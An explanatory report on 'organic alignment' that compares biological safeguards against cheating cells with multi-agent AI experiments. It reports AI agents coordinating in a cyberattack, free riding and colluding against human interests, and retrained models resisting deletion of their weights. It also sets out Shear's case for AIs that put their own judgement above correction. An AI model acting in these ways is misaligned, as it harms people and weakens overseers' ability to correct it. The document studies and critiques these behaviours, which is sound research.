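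Treatments based on signals from embryos have much weaker support. In a trial of 179 liver-cancer patients, tumours shrank or disappeared in 20% of those who took an extract of zebrafish embryos. The researchers stopped assigning patients at random because the early results looked so good, which makes the comparison less reliable. In another group's trial of 61 patients, a hormone drug gave better long-term survival than the extract. Nobody has identified an active ingredient in the extract.

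Restoring signals to a cell can work only if the cell can still respond to them. Teratocarcinoma cells could, as could some of the tadpole cells with an active cancer gene. But a cell that keeps its cancer gene may need the signal for life, and any tumour cell that cannot respond will keep dividing while the others stop. Its descendants will make up a growing share of the tumour, and the body still has to kill or expel them.

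## What do the advocates of organic alignment propose?

Softmax wants to train AI systems to care about a larger whole that includes people, instead of training them to obey. Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin founded the San Francisco company, which had about ten staff when they announced it in early 2025. Shear had earlier co-founded the video site Twitch and was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in 2023. Softmax lists Michael Levin among its collaborators, and Shear, much like Levin, describes cells as agents that want to play their part in a body.

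Some of the company's claims are empirical, for example that evolution usually aligns living things this way and that smarter agents align themselves better. Others are moral, most importantly Shear's view that it is wrong to steer a being that cannot steer you back. The moral claims could be right even if the empirical ones are wrong, and vice versa.

### The training plan

Softmax's *Essays and research* dates the mission statement to April 2025. It also lists two essays that Bloomin and Shear published in October 2026. *Origins of Trust* discusses where people's trust in AI systems comes from, and *The Field of AI Alignment* surveys the main approaches and their weak points.

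The mission statement takes the body as its model. A liver cell and a muscle cell do different things all day, but Softmax holds that at a deeper level both have the goal of keeping the organism flourishing. Together they form a new individual, with goals that are more than the sum of the cells' own. The company hopes to produce something similar in software through *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in which several AI agents act in a shared environment and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns them rewards. The plan has four steps:

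1. Agents in simple, game-like worlds learn to align with one another in small groups.
2. Each group that succeeds becomes a larger and more capable agent.
3. The behaviour of these larger agents provides the environment in which the next agents learn.
4. The researchers repeat the cycle until the agents are complex enough to align with humans.

This is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning because much of each agent's environment consists of other agents that are also learning. The rules of chess never change, but a role that suits the group today may be useless once the other agents change theirs. Softmax therefore thinks the agents need a learning process as general as evolution or culture.

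In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, a late 2025 discussion, Shear compares the plan with the history of language models. Researchers spent years training models directly on the tasks they wanted done, but got much further by first training a model on almost every kind of text and then adapting it. Shear wants to do the same for social life by training agents on every kind of cooperation and competition, including teams that break up and rules that change partway through. The agents should then acquire a strong *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others want and how they will interpret one's actions. Language models at the time were poor at this and could not tell, for example, when to join in a group chat.

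The mission statement is least specific about the second step. Cooperation alone does not make a group an individual by West and colleagues' standard, and the statement does not explain how software agents would come to reproduce only as a group or lose their conflicts of interest.

### Did evolution find it first?

Softmax uses the word "organic" because it believes evolution has aligned living things this way more often than in any other way. Its examples are bodies, animal packs, human families and nations, and forests in which fungal threads connect the trees.

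Bodies are the best of these examples, because trillions of cells do cooperate without a leader. But human societies do not count as individuals by West's standard. Forests are the weakest example. In 2023 the ecologist Justine Karst and colleagues reviewed the field studies and found too little evidence for the popular idea that trees help one another through fungal networks.

A young cell takes on its role in the body by responding to signals from its neighbours. It responds that way because of its genes, which spread because bodies with cooperative cells left more offspring. The cells are also nearly clones, so kin selection favours helping the body. Even in bodies, then, it is misleading to say that cells "learn" to come together. Evolutionary history shows that selection among bodies can produce cooperative parts over many generations, but it is much weaker evidence that unrelated agents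 will come to share a goal by learning from one another.

Critics have also pointed out that evolution may have used this route only because no other was available. Evolution can only modify organisms that already exist, and each modification has to work well enough for its carriers to survive. Engineers can plan a new design and build it. They made cars, for example, even though no large animal rolls on wheels. Evolution's heavy use of alignment from below therefore does not show that alignment from above would fail for designers who are able to try it.

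Shear also makes an argument against control from above that doesn't depend on evolution. In Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, he points to the work-to-rule strike, in which employees protest by doing exactly what their instructions require. Most organisations soon stop functioning, because workers normally adapt their orders to circumstances the managers did not foresee. This is good evidence that rules are not enough on their own. But most companies also keep their managers and contracts, so the example doesn't show that an organisation could manage without them.

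### Do smarter agents align themselves better?

Softmax argues that hierarchical alignment works until the rules or the person in charge is wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter. Control therefore works best on weak systems, which need it least, and fails on powerful ones. An agent that aligns itself should get better at it as it gets smarter.

In the Complex Systems interview, Shear compares cells, dogs and people. Cells are aligned with the body but don't know it. A dog seems to experience itself as part of a pack. People can also compare groups, choose which to belong to, and work on staying loyal. Shear describes membership as an *attractor*, a state a system tends to return to after a disturbance. An AI would be organically aligned if it understood itself as part of humanity and deliberately acted to remain part of it.

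Intelligence would help such an AI stay aligned only if it already had that goal. An agent that is good at predicting what others will do is also better able to deceive them. Shear partly accepts this, since he expects some AI systems to turn out badly, as some people do.

Softmax's own essay *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) contains evidence that more reasoning does not always make AI more cooperative. It discusses an online poll in which everyone has to press one of two buttons. If more than half press blue, everybody lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live.

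A person who presses red is certain to survive, so red looks like the rational choice unless a single vote is likely to decide the result. But for everyone to survive, either everyone must press red or a majority must press blue. The most people die when blue falls just short of a majority. If 49% press blue, all of them die.

Agarwal reports that language models often chose blue when they answered quickly, and red more often when they reasoned at length. Agarwal attributes this to developers training models to reason on mathematics and programming problems, where it helps to ignore the social setting and look for the best individual move. The evidence is weak, because small changes in wording alter the answers. Red is also not always the uncooperative choice, because if everyone knows that the whole population will press red, pressing it is best for all. Still, these results do not support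 the idea that general intelligence is enough to improve alignment.

### Reinforcement learning from social evolution

Agarwal concludes that AI systems need a different kind of training. Models became much better at programming once developers trained them on tasks whose answers a computer could check, and Agarwal proposes a social equivalent called *reinforcement learning from social evolution*. Agents would earn rewards for reasoning well about one another and for finding cooperative arrangements that last even when some agents could gain by breaking them. They would have to bargain, form coalitions, protect their reputations and repair lost trust, and their actions would have real consequences inside the simulation.

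The comparison with programming is imperfect because a program either passes its tests or fails them, while nobody has a similar test for good cooperation. Two companies that fix prices, for example, cooperate well at their customers' expense. Somebody has to decide which kinds of cooperation to reward, and in Softmax's simulations the researchers will do so. Organic alignment would then begin with control from above, even if the agents later learned mostly from one another.

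Agarwal's essay is more cautious than the mission statement about where this could lead. Agarwal admits that multicellular life and human societies, the models for a world of cooperating agents, have also produced cancers, mass slavery, factory farming and the risk of nuclear war. AI agents that learn among themselves might become better at hiding their motives, or settle into group habits that are hard to change.

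Agarwal gives two reasons for trying anyway. One is that many AI agents may end up living alongside one another and humans whatever Softmax does. The other is that the main alternative, a single very powerful AI, would have to be aligned correctly on the first attempt, whereas agents in a network would be limited by their reputations and by one another.

### Alignment that never finishes

In The Cognitive Revolution, Shear objects to the phrase "aligned AI" because a system has to be aligned to something. Developers who use the phrase usually mean that the AI does what they want. He prefers to think of alignment as a process. A family, for example, stays together because its members keep repairing their relationships, and a body keeps adjusting how many red blood cells it makes.

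He thinks morality works the same way. People once accepted slavery and later realised that it was wrong, which he considers a real discovery. An AI that follows today's rules perfectly could not make the next moral discovery.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, also doubts that anyone could settle the right values once and build them into an AI. But he looks to politics for the continuing process. In a liberal democracy, people with different values live under shared institutions and argue, and their values change over time. On this view, the process takes place among people, and an AI can simply follow instructions well within it. Krier also asked what Shear's alternative would look like in an actual AI system.

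Part of Shear's proposal is that the AI must keep learning after its release. Developers normally train a language model and then freeze its *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned. Shear argues in the Complex Systems interview that a frozen model cannot stay aligned with a family or a country that keeps changing. But continued training can make a model lose what it knew before (*catastrophic forgetting*) or settle on one rigid way of responding (*mode collapse*).

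Shear thinks every system that keeps learning eventually runs into one problem or the other, and he regards this as a form of ageing. He proposes that each AI reproduce before it declines, by compressing what it has learned into a "seed" from which a new AI can grow. He calls this digital biology. The seed resembles the single-cell stage in an animal's life, although Shear intends it to let learning continue, not to stop cheats from spreading.

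He imagines hundreds of millions or billions of such systems, each attached mainly to the people around it and through them to wider circles. An AI that tried to grow without limit and take over would be like a cancer. He hopes most would not want to, for the same reason he would refuse unlimited power if it meant losing his family. If one went wrong, others could respond as an immune system does.

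### Is it wrong to steer an AI?

Shear's moral argument is that steering an AI is using a tool if the AI is a machine, but keeping a slave if it is a being with no say in return. He expects any AI with general intelligence to be a being, because it will think and judge for itself.

Krier disagrees. He told The Cognitive Revolution that even an AI far more intelligent than people could remain a tool, which he thinks of as an extension of human agency. He thinks that intelligence alone does not entitle anything to more care, and that what a system is made of matters. A model that reports being hungry has no body that needs food, and it can be copied, whereas a person who is stabbed may die.

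Shear then asked what observation would change Krier's mind. Krier said he was open to changing it but had no clear answer. He added that mistakes in either direction do harm, so uncertainty alone does not oblige us to treat every such system as a being.

To decide whether a system is a being, Shear would look inside it for states it keeps returning to, as a body returns to its normal temperature, and then for further states that track those. He thinks pleasure and pain need at least two such levels, and something like human thought needs about six. He was sure that the language models of 2025 would fail this test. Krier insists that outward behaviour is not enough to identify a being, and Shear's test also depends on what happens inside. They disagree more about what general intelligence will turn out to be than about whether to look inside.

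Shear also makes a practical argument that would hold even if Krier were right that AI is only a tool. An uncontrolled superhuman tool is obviously dangerous, but he thinks a controlled one is too, because it gives one person far more power than they have the wisdom to use. A mad king needs other people to carry out his orders, and they eventually stop, whereas a perfectly obedient AI would keep obeying. Shear concludes that the only good outcome is an AI that cares about people and can refuse them.

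This argument supports the claim that total obedience is dangerous better than it supports the claim that an AI needs to be a being. Developers already train models to refuse some harmful requests, without assuming that the models care about anyone. And an AI that decides for itself when to refuse may also refuse when its users are right.

Shear supports building AI tools of limited power and methods for steering them, and would accept a law that capped their power and banned central systems of control over them. Softmax's early goals are modest. Shear would be pleased with an AI that cared about its companions as a dog does and watched for scams on a computer.

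### An AI without a specification

Most alignment researchers want an AI that follows a written specification and is *corrigible*, meaning it lets people correct it or shut it down. After Softmax announced its plans, a critic asked online how training in simulated social worlds could produce such an AI.

Shear argues that any specification of goodness is a simplified model that will fail in situations its writers never imagined, which a superhuman AI is bound to create. In his view, corrigibility only moves the problem to the people giving orders, who will sooner or later ask for something harmful. He sees no stable solution except an AI that regards itself as part of human civilisation, depends on it, and on reflection wants it to flourish.

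The critic replied that it does matter in the end whether an AI itself endorses its goals, but that developers could get it to do so while also making the AI follow a specification and accept correction.

Shear is probably right that any fixed specification would eventually fail. But people can rewrite a specification, and a corrigible AI would let them. Like a specification, an AI's learned sense of care is a simplified model of what is good for people, and it could fail in new situations. If it did, an AI that put its own judgement first might not let anyone repair it. Shear's proposal therefore depends on getting care right at least as much as the usual approach depends on getting the rules right.

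### Could humans and AI become one individual?

Some biologists have asked whether humans and AI could merge the way two microbes merged to form the complex cell. Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist who studies how groups of bacteria become individuals, discussed the possibility in 2023. He and Michael Hochberg returned to it in 2025 in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* They argue that growing dependence between humans and AI could eventually produce a unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. Unlike Softmax, they describe this union as a possibility and do not recommend it.

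Dependence alone would not let natural selection act on combinations of humans and AI. The combinations would also have to reproduce as units and pass on the differences that made some more successful than others. Today's AI systems do not meet these conditions, because millions of people use the same model and a company can replace it for all of them in a day. Selection could act if parents passed a personal AI on to each child, along with everything it had learned about the family, and if some of these systems helped families raise more children. The AI's lineage would then depend on the family's, like that of a symbiont passed from parent to offspring. This selection would be slow, because human generations last 25 years or more. It could be faster if the units were companies or communities, which can form, split and fail within a few years.

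The environment can create these conditions without the parts arranging them. In 2020, Andrew Black, Pierrick Bourrat and Rainey modelled cells living in separate patches of food, where a few cells from surviving patches founded new ones. Fast-growing cells outcompeted slower ones within a patch but could use up its food before any of them could leave. When opportunities to leave were far apart, slower growth evolved because patches of slower cells lasted until cells could leave. The layout of the environment had made each patch behave like a reproducing individual, an effect the researchers call *ecological scaffolding*. For humans and AI, laws or business practices could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

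Selection would favour whatever made such a union more successful, whether or not the AI cared about people or people were better off. Softmax hopes more narrowly for a whole in which the parts flourish and keep their own identities.

### Individuals that form by learning

In *Design for an Individual* (2022), Richard Watson, Levin and Christopher Buckley offer a theory closer to Softmax's idea that parts become a whole by learning. Watson and Levin developed the theory further in 2023. They try to explain how individuals arise, and do not argue that humans should merge with AI.

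The theory starts from artificial neural networks, which can learn as a whole although each connection changes only in response to the units it joins. Watson, Rob Mills and Buckley had shown in 2011 how this could work among selfish agents. In their model, each agent chooses between two states. Some pairs do better if they match and others if they differ, so no arrangement suits everyone. The simulation then works as follows:

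1. Each agent keeps switching to whichever state suits it best, until none can gain by switching alone. The result is usually a mediocre compromise for the group.
2. The researchers scramble the states and let the agents settle again, many times over.
3. Meanwhile, each agent slowly adjusts how strongly it responds to the others, in whatever direction makes it better off at that moment.

Good compromises tend to be easier to reach than bad ones, so these small adjustments reinforce the good ones more often. Eventually the group regularly finds arrangements better than almost any it reached at the start, even though no agent was trying to help it.

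The 2022 paper adds a hypothesis about when such a group becomes an individual. Suppose two cells thrive only if one swims and the other feeds. The value of each role then depends on what the other cell does. Simple networks need additional layers to learn this kind of relationship. Watson and colleagues propose that evolution needs a similar structure to create a new individual, and that this structure could in principle arise without kinship or selection between groups.

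If they are right, a lack of kinship need not prevent humans and AI from forming a whole. But the 2011 model leaves out the main problem in bodies and colonies, which is that one member can gain while others lose, as when a worker lays eggs or a cell keeps dividing. The model's connections are symmetrical, so two agents both gain whenever they satisfy the connection between them. Agents that merely learn to coordinate have no defence against a member that gains at the others' expense.

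## What have experiments with groups of artificial agents shown?

Artificial agents can evolve or learn to cooperate and punish cheats, but they usually do so because researchers built in a reward for it. Language models cooperate in some games and free ride in others, and small changes to their instructions can reverse the result. In a simulated economy where giving to people slowed an agent's growth, most giving disappeared within 100 rounds.

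### Digital organisms and learned punishment

In 2019, Matthew Moreno and Charles Ofria created a world of simulated cells that copied themselves with mutations and could collect more resources by coordinating with their neighbours. Groups of these cells evolved to reproduce as units. Some cells shared resources and gave up reproducing, and groups set resources aside for the offspring that would found new groups. Cells also evolved a form of apoptosis in response to mutations. Some populations put their resources into small groups, and others into larger groups made up of small ones.

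This is close to what Softmax hopes to achieve at ever larger scales. However, Moreno and Ofria wrote the cells' strategies by hand and let evolution adjust the settings. They also defined the two group sizes in advance.

Raphael Köster and colleagues reported in 2022 that agents can learn to punish. They used reinforcement learning to train agents to gather berries, including a slow-acting poisonous kind. Eating a forbidden berry marked an agent, and others earned a reward for punishing it. The agents learned to avoid the poison sooner if the rules also banned a harmless berry, apparently because this gave them more practice at enforcing and obeying rules. But because the researchers rewarded punishment, the experiment removed the problem of second-order free riding.

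### Softmax's test of teamwork

Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a set of games meant to measure how well an AI agent works with others. In the first game, Cogs vs Clips, a team of agents called Cogs captures and defends territory against automated opponents called Clips. Softmax's *CoGames*, the guide to the game's software, lists four roles: Miner, Aligner, Scrambler and Scout. Miners collect the resources that Aligners need to capture neutral sites, and Scramblers break the opponents' hold on other sites so that Aligners can take them. Each agent sees only part of the map and can communicate only by moving or displaying simple symbols.

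Softmax puts agents from different developers on the same team, so an agent cannot rely on partners it trained with. The whole team receives one score. Softmax measures an agent's value by comparing how teams score with and without it. If teams average 50 points without the agent and 56 with it, its value is +6. An agent that hinders its teammates has a negative value.

This is a sensible way to measure teamwork with strangers, but it does not test whether agents resist the temptation to cheat. Because the score is shared, no agent can gain by harming its team, much like the clones in Frank's model. Softmax planned later games in which people would take part and agents would have to develop shared goals and coordinate between several groups.

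Softmax has since replaced CoGames with a new platform, Coworld, according to a May 2026 announcement on the package's page in PyPI, the public library of Python software (*cogames*, 2026). The built-in version of Cogs vs Clips did not move to Coworld. Softmax describes Coworld as a collection of games in which people and their coding agents compete in leagues, and says anyone can create new games for it.

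Softmax's descriptions of the benchmark and of Coworld report no results showing that alignment scales from small groups to larger ones. Softmax's training plan depends on this scaling, because each successful group is supposed to become a larger agent.

### Do language models free ride?

Economists study free riding with the *public goods game*. Players choose how many tokens to put into a common pool, and the experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among them. If four players share a pool that doubles, each token contributed becomes two for the group but returns only half a token to the player who gave it.

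In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) gave eight models this choice 100 times each. Half were *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Developer | Standard model | Contributed | Reasoning version | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Flash Thinking | 2% |
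| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | With extended thinking | 93% |

The researchers then had groups of four play ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o averaged 3,932 points, while groups of only o1 averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, whose contributions fell over time, but groups with more o1 players earned less. This matches models of group selection, in which cheaters do better than cooperators in the same group, but groups with more cheaters do worse than other groups.

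Reasoning is not always the cause of selfish play. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in one-off games. The newer models nearly always acted selfishly, and so did a version of Gemini 3 Flash that answered without reasoning. GPT-4o free rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game, although each token contributed returned half a token to its giver, the same as in Li and Shirado's game. Tewolde and colleagues had told every model to maximise its own points and had asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, and either instruction could explain why GPT-4o behaved differently in the two studies.

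Other models cooperate even when doing so leaves them worse off on average. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues gave each of six players 40 units and let them pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, a catastrophe might destroy everyone's savings. Each player's equal share of the target is 20 units, which is worth paying only if the chance of catastrophe is above 50%. At 30%, players keep an average of 28 units each if nobody pays, but only 20 if the group reaches the target.

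Four of the five models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5, paid about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk. When asked separately, several correctly said which choice would earn more, but they hardly changed what they paid.

Copies of one model can therefore cooperate just by following the same habit. In mixed groups, a single agent that stopped contributing in the last round could make the group miss the target. This supports Softmax's decision to test agents with unfamiliar partners.

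Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* and found that just swapping the order of two options in the instructions reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A model that cooperates in one experiment may therefore not cooperate in another.

### Do they punish free riders?

People often keep contributions high by paying to punish free riders. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted a human experiment to test whether language models would do the same. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round they received 20 tokens and chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that didn't. Members of the sanctioning group could spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

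| Players | Average contribution | Free riders (gave 5 or less) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in the original experiment | 18.3 | Close to 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0 |
| o3-mini (medium reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, while people did the opposite. The Llama agents contributed as much as people with almost no punishment. Their preference for rewards made some sense, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, whereas a punishment destroys four tokens. But they had no free riders, so the experiment does not show that rewards would work against determined cheats.

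Models sometimes punish unfair behavior. In another of Li and Shirado's games, a bystander could pay to punish someone who had treated a third person unfairly. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials, and the reasoning model o1 did so in 59. With DeepSeek, the reasoning model punished slightly more often than the standard one.

Agents that write their own rules may be reluctant to make members pay to punish others. Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, let six copies of the model GPT-OSS-120B propose rules and vote on them. They compared these rules with ones that an automated search had found in advance, including one that told agents to pay to punish anyone who did not contribute. In 30 runs, the agents suggested minimum contributions and a 5% penalty for giving too little, but never a rule that made a member bear the cost of enforcement.

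In the public goods game, the searched rules scored 0.47 out of a maximum of about 0.6, and the agents' own rules scored 0.38. The researchers then changed the game so that each contributed token shrank to three-quarters of a token. The punishment imposed under the searched rules still made everyone contribute, even though contributing was now harmful, and these rules scored worse than the agents' own (0.48 against 0.54).

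Niranjani and colleagues think that self-governing groups are reluctant to sanction their own members. This is possible, but they tested only one model, and only ten of the 30 runs used the public goods game.

Agents may not need to punish if the rules make cooperation profitable. Tewolde and colleagues measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation their models achieved:

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
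|---|---|
| One-off game | 7% |
| Changing partners who can see each other's past choices | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that acts for players who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts that attach payments to players' choices | 80% |

The researchers then simulated selection by making models that earned more become more common. Selection alone made cooperation even rarer, but models given contracts, mediators or repeated play achieved nearly all of the possible gain. This fits the biological evidence that enforcement can sustain cooperation without kinship, although contracts and mediators work only if something outside the group makes them binding.

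### Would agents keep giving to people?

Agents can cooperate in ways that do not serve people. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that many supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated in a cyberattack.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) asks whether agents could keep one another working for people's benefit after people had lost control of them. The experiment simulates 100 farms, each managed by the language model GPT-6 Luna. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and a farm has to trade with one of the other kind to make beer. Each farm then divides its beer between people and its own expansion.

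In each round, 40 farms die and new ones replace them. A farm that invests more beer in expansion is more likely to win a new farm, which inherits its *constitution*, a short list of written principles. A farm that gives beer to people instead therefore helps rival constitutions spread.

All the farms begin with a principle of giving beer to people, usually at least half of it. After every round, each farm revises its constitution based on its recent results. The model also has a 25% chance of replacing one principle with a new one. Farms can read a partner's constitution before trading, so they can refuse to trade with selfish farms.

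Chassang compared four starting constitutions. *Altruists* trade with anyone. *Enforcers* refuse partners that do not promise people at least 40% of their beer. *Norm enforcers* also refuse partners that are not equally selective. *Pragmatic enforcers* give less to people and relax their trading rules when others are giving little. These are the averages from ten runs of 100 rounds:

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to people | Total beer given | Successful trades |
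|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Enforcement clearly helped. Norm enforcers gave people a larger share than ordinary enforcers did, but they refused so many trades that people received hardly any more beer. Giving declined under all four constitutions. By the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with the first three gave away an average of about 6% of their beer.

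### Why the giving collapsed

Ordinary enforcement is vulnerable to second-order free riding. A farm that gives to people but stops refusing selfish partners loses nothing, because nobody checks whether it enforces the rule. As such farms spread, selfish farms find more partners. Norm enforcement solves this by excluding farms that stop enforcing.

To see why norm enforcement also fails, Chassang used a simpler model with only two types of farm. Suppose norm enforcers give away half their beer and selfish farms give nothing. Farms meet at random, but enforcers refuse to trade with selfish farms, so each type can trade only with its own.

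1. If 10% of farms are selfish, an enforcer can trade in 90% of its meetings and keeps half the beer, so it invests an average of 0.45 units. A selfish farm can trade in only 10% of its meetings and invests 0.10. The enforcers win.
2. If 40% are selfish, an enforcer invests 0.30 and a selfish farm 0.40. The selfish farms win.
3. The two types do equally well when a third of the farms are selfish.

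Selfish farms therefore need to reach only a third of the population by chance before selection favors them, while enforcers starting from zero would need to reach two-thirds. With ten farms, one replacement at a time, and rare mutations equally likely in both directions, the population would consist entirely of enforcers only about 0.2% of the time, and even less often in larger populations.

Chassang thinks it is optimistic to assume equal mutation rates, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it. In the simulation, farms' commitments to people gradually became vaguer or conditional, or were replaced by notes about which seeds grew best. Farms seldom became completely selfish all at once.

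Pragmatic enforcers avoid much of the disadvantage of being in a minority. In the simple model, they behave selfishly when they are few and give to people only once they are a large majority. If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the population consists only of pragmatic enforcers at least half the time. They also gave people the most beer in the full simulation, but their advantage over the other enforcers was only borderline statistically significant, and their giving still declined.

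We can infer little about real AI systems from the speed of the collapse, because Chassang set high rates of death and rewriting to reduce the computation needed. The farms also could not hide their principles, whereas a real agent might publish a generous constitution and ignore it, which would make enforcement harder.

On the other hand, the model gives people no way to intervene and assumes that the agents gain nothing by helping them. Through policing, honeybees protect a colony they depend on, whereas the farms would grow faster if they all stopped giving. Chassang notes that this makes the problem harder than maintaining cooperation within a human group.

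### Separating roles and information

Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, tries to get reliable work from unreliable agents by restricting what each one can see. The system writes documents using Claude 4.5 models in separate roles. A Composer drafts the text from source documents, and a Corroborator checks its claims against them. A Critic then judges the argument without seeing the sources. The software gives the Critic no way to open them, so the restriction does not depend on the Critic following instructions.

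The system worked on 474 projects and completed 69% of them. The Corroborator judged 733 documents and found unsupported claims in 52%. In 98 projects with complete scores, the Critic's rating rose by an average of 25 points out of 100 between the first and final drafts. Completed projects cost an average of $0.29.

One task asked for a literature review but supplied only a page of search results. The Composer at first invented themes for the review, and the Corroborator rejected the draft. By the fourth attempt, the Composer refused to invent anything and suggested other ways to proceed. The Critic gave this answer 85 points, just enough to pass.

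The system produced these numbers by judging its own work, and Waites had no independent experts check them. The process also partly guaranteed the rise in ratings, because drafts went back for revision until they reached 85. Waites did not compare the system with a single agent, or with a version whose Critic could see the sources, so nobody can tell whether separating the roles caused the improvement. The Composer and Corroborator also came from the same family of models and might miss some of the same errors.

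## Would the biological safeguards work between AI and humans?

Most of the safeguards in bodies and colonies would not work between AI systems and humans unless people built substitutes for them. Humans and AI share no genes, do not reproduce together and act at very different speeds. Sanctions come closest to working already, because people still control the computers, electricity and money that AI systems need.

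| Safeguard | What makes it work in biology | Does this hold between AI and humans? | Engineered substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common descent | Helping relatives spreads the helper's own genes | No. Copies of a model share weights with each other, not with people | Rewards in training that depend on how others do |
| Bottleneck | A body starts from one cell, so a cheating mutation has no cooperators to exploit | Only among copies of one model | Starting every copy from the same weights |
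| Separate germ line | Changes in body cells cannot reach the next generation | Partly, while people decide what goes into the next model | Limits on what AI systems can pass to successors |
| Membership checks | Markers vary between individuals and are hard to fake | No. A genuine copy can still behave badly | Artificial immune systems |
| Self-destruction | A dying cell's genes survive in its relatives | No, but designers can impose it | Programs that stop unless they keep receiving permission to run |
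| Sanctions | One partner controls what the other needs and can tell who contributed | Mostly, for now | Contracts and legal identities for AI agents |
| Policing | Cheats are few, easy to recognise and unable to resist | Not if the AI is faster or more capable than its police | AI systems that police other AI systems |

### The kinship problem

The nearest thing to a clone in AI is a copy of a model, and companies run many copies of the same weights at once. If the comparison with bodies holds literally, these copies will side with one another and people will be outsiders. The result would resemble the Cape honeybee clone in its hosts' hives more than it would a body.

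Model weights are not selected the way genes are. A company copies a model because customers want to use it, whether or not its copies have helped one another, so selection has had little chance to produce loyalty among the copies.

Developers can also shape a model's goals directly, and models with the same weights need not share goals. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* points out that developers could have Claude and GPT take turns writing responses and train them as a single player. They could also give copies of one model separate rewards, so that no copy had a direct incentive to help the others.

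A shared reward is a better counterpart to relatedness than shared weights, because it determines whose success counts. In principle, developers could reward AI systems for how well people do. But someone would have to measure how well people are doing, and a model can learn something different from what its developers intended.

### Do models treat their copies as themselves?

Without special training, models rarely describe an identical deployment as themselves. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, told five open-weight models about another deployment identical to their own. In fewer than 1% of answers, the model called it "me".

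Hao and Ho then retrained the models to use "I" for one of five things: their weights, the process currently running, their model family, their goal or their preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each definition stated only what the model is, with no wishes or value judgements. These are the averages for three of the definitions:

| What "I" refers to | Calls an identical copy "me" | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model |
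|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |

The original models were a little more willing to give way to a stranger than to a copy, whereas kin loyalty would make them favor the copy. After retraining, models that identified with their weights usually accepted shutdown if a copy survived. They also rejected a proposal to delete every copy of their weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models did.

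This resembles the position of a skin cell, whose genes survive in the egg or sperm cells. The same training made each copy more expendable but also made the whole line harder to retire. These were choices in written scenarios, and none of the five definitions of self included people, so the experiment does not show whether a model could learn to count humans as part of itself.

### Similarity in place of relatedness

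Models often cooperate more with partners like themselves, as kin do, but apparently for a different reason. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, 2026) tested nine models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. They told each model how similar its partner was, from 0% to 100%.

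Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and stopped cooperating at higher levels.

Kundu and colleagues explain the common pattern with a model in which an agent that changes its choice expects a similar partner to change too. Suppose cooperating costs *c* and gives the partner *b*, and the partner will make the same change with probability *s*. Cooperation then pays when

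*sb* > *c*

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with similarity in place of relatedness. If an agent gives up 2 to provide its partner with 5, cooperating benefits the agent once similarity is above 40%. But a worker bee can spread her genes by helping a sister who never helps her back, whereas this kind of agent gains only if its partner cooperates too. Consistent with this, the models' written reasoning nearly always mentioned their own payoff and seldom the welfare of both players.

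Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, separated the effect of making similar choices from the effect of being a copy of the same model. Across more than 200,000 decisions, the seven models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched theirs as with a copy whose choices matched. People whose decisions did not track a model's would therefore miss out on this cooperation, even if the model had no loyalty to other AI systems.

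Similarity is also a fragile basis for cooperation. In experiments by Kundu and colleagues, some models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and cooperation fell when there were more than two players. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that knowing a partner is a copy helps when both players should do the same thing, but can hurt when they need to do different things. Embryonic cells with the same genes avoid this problem because they receive different signals in different positions.

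### Which AI is the individual?

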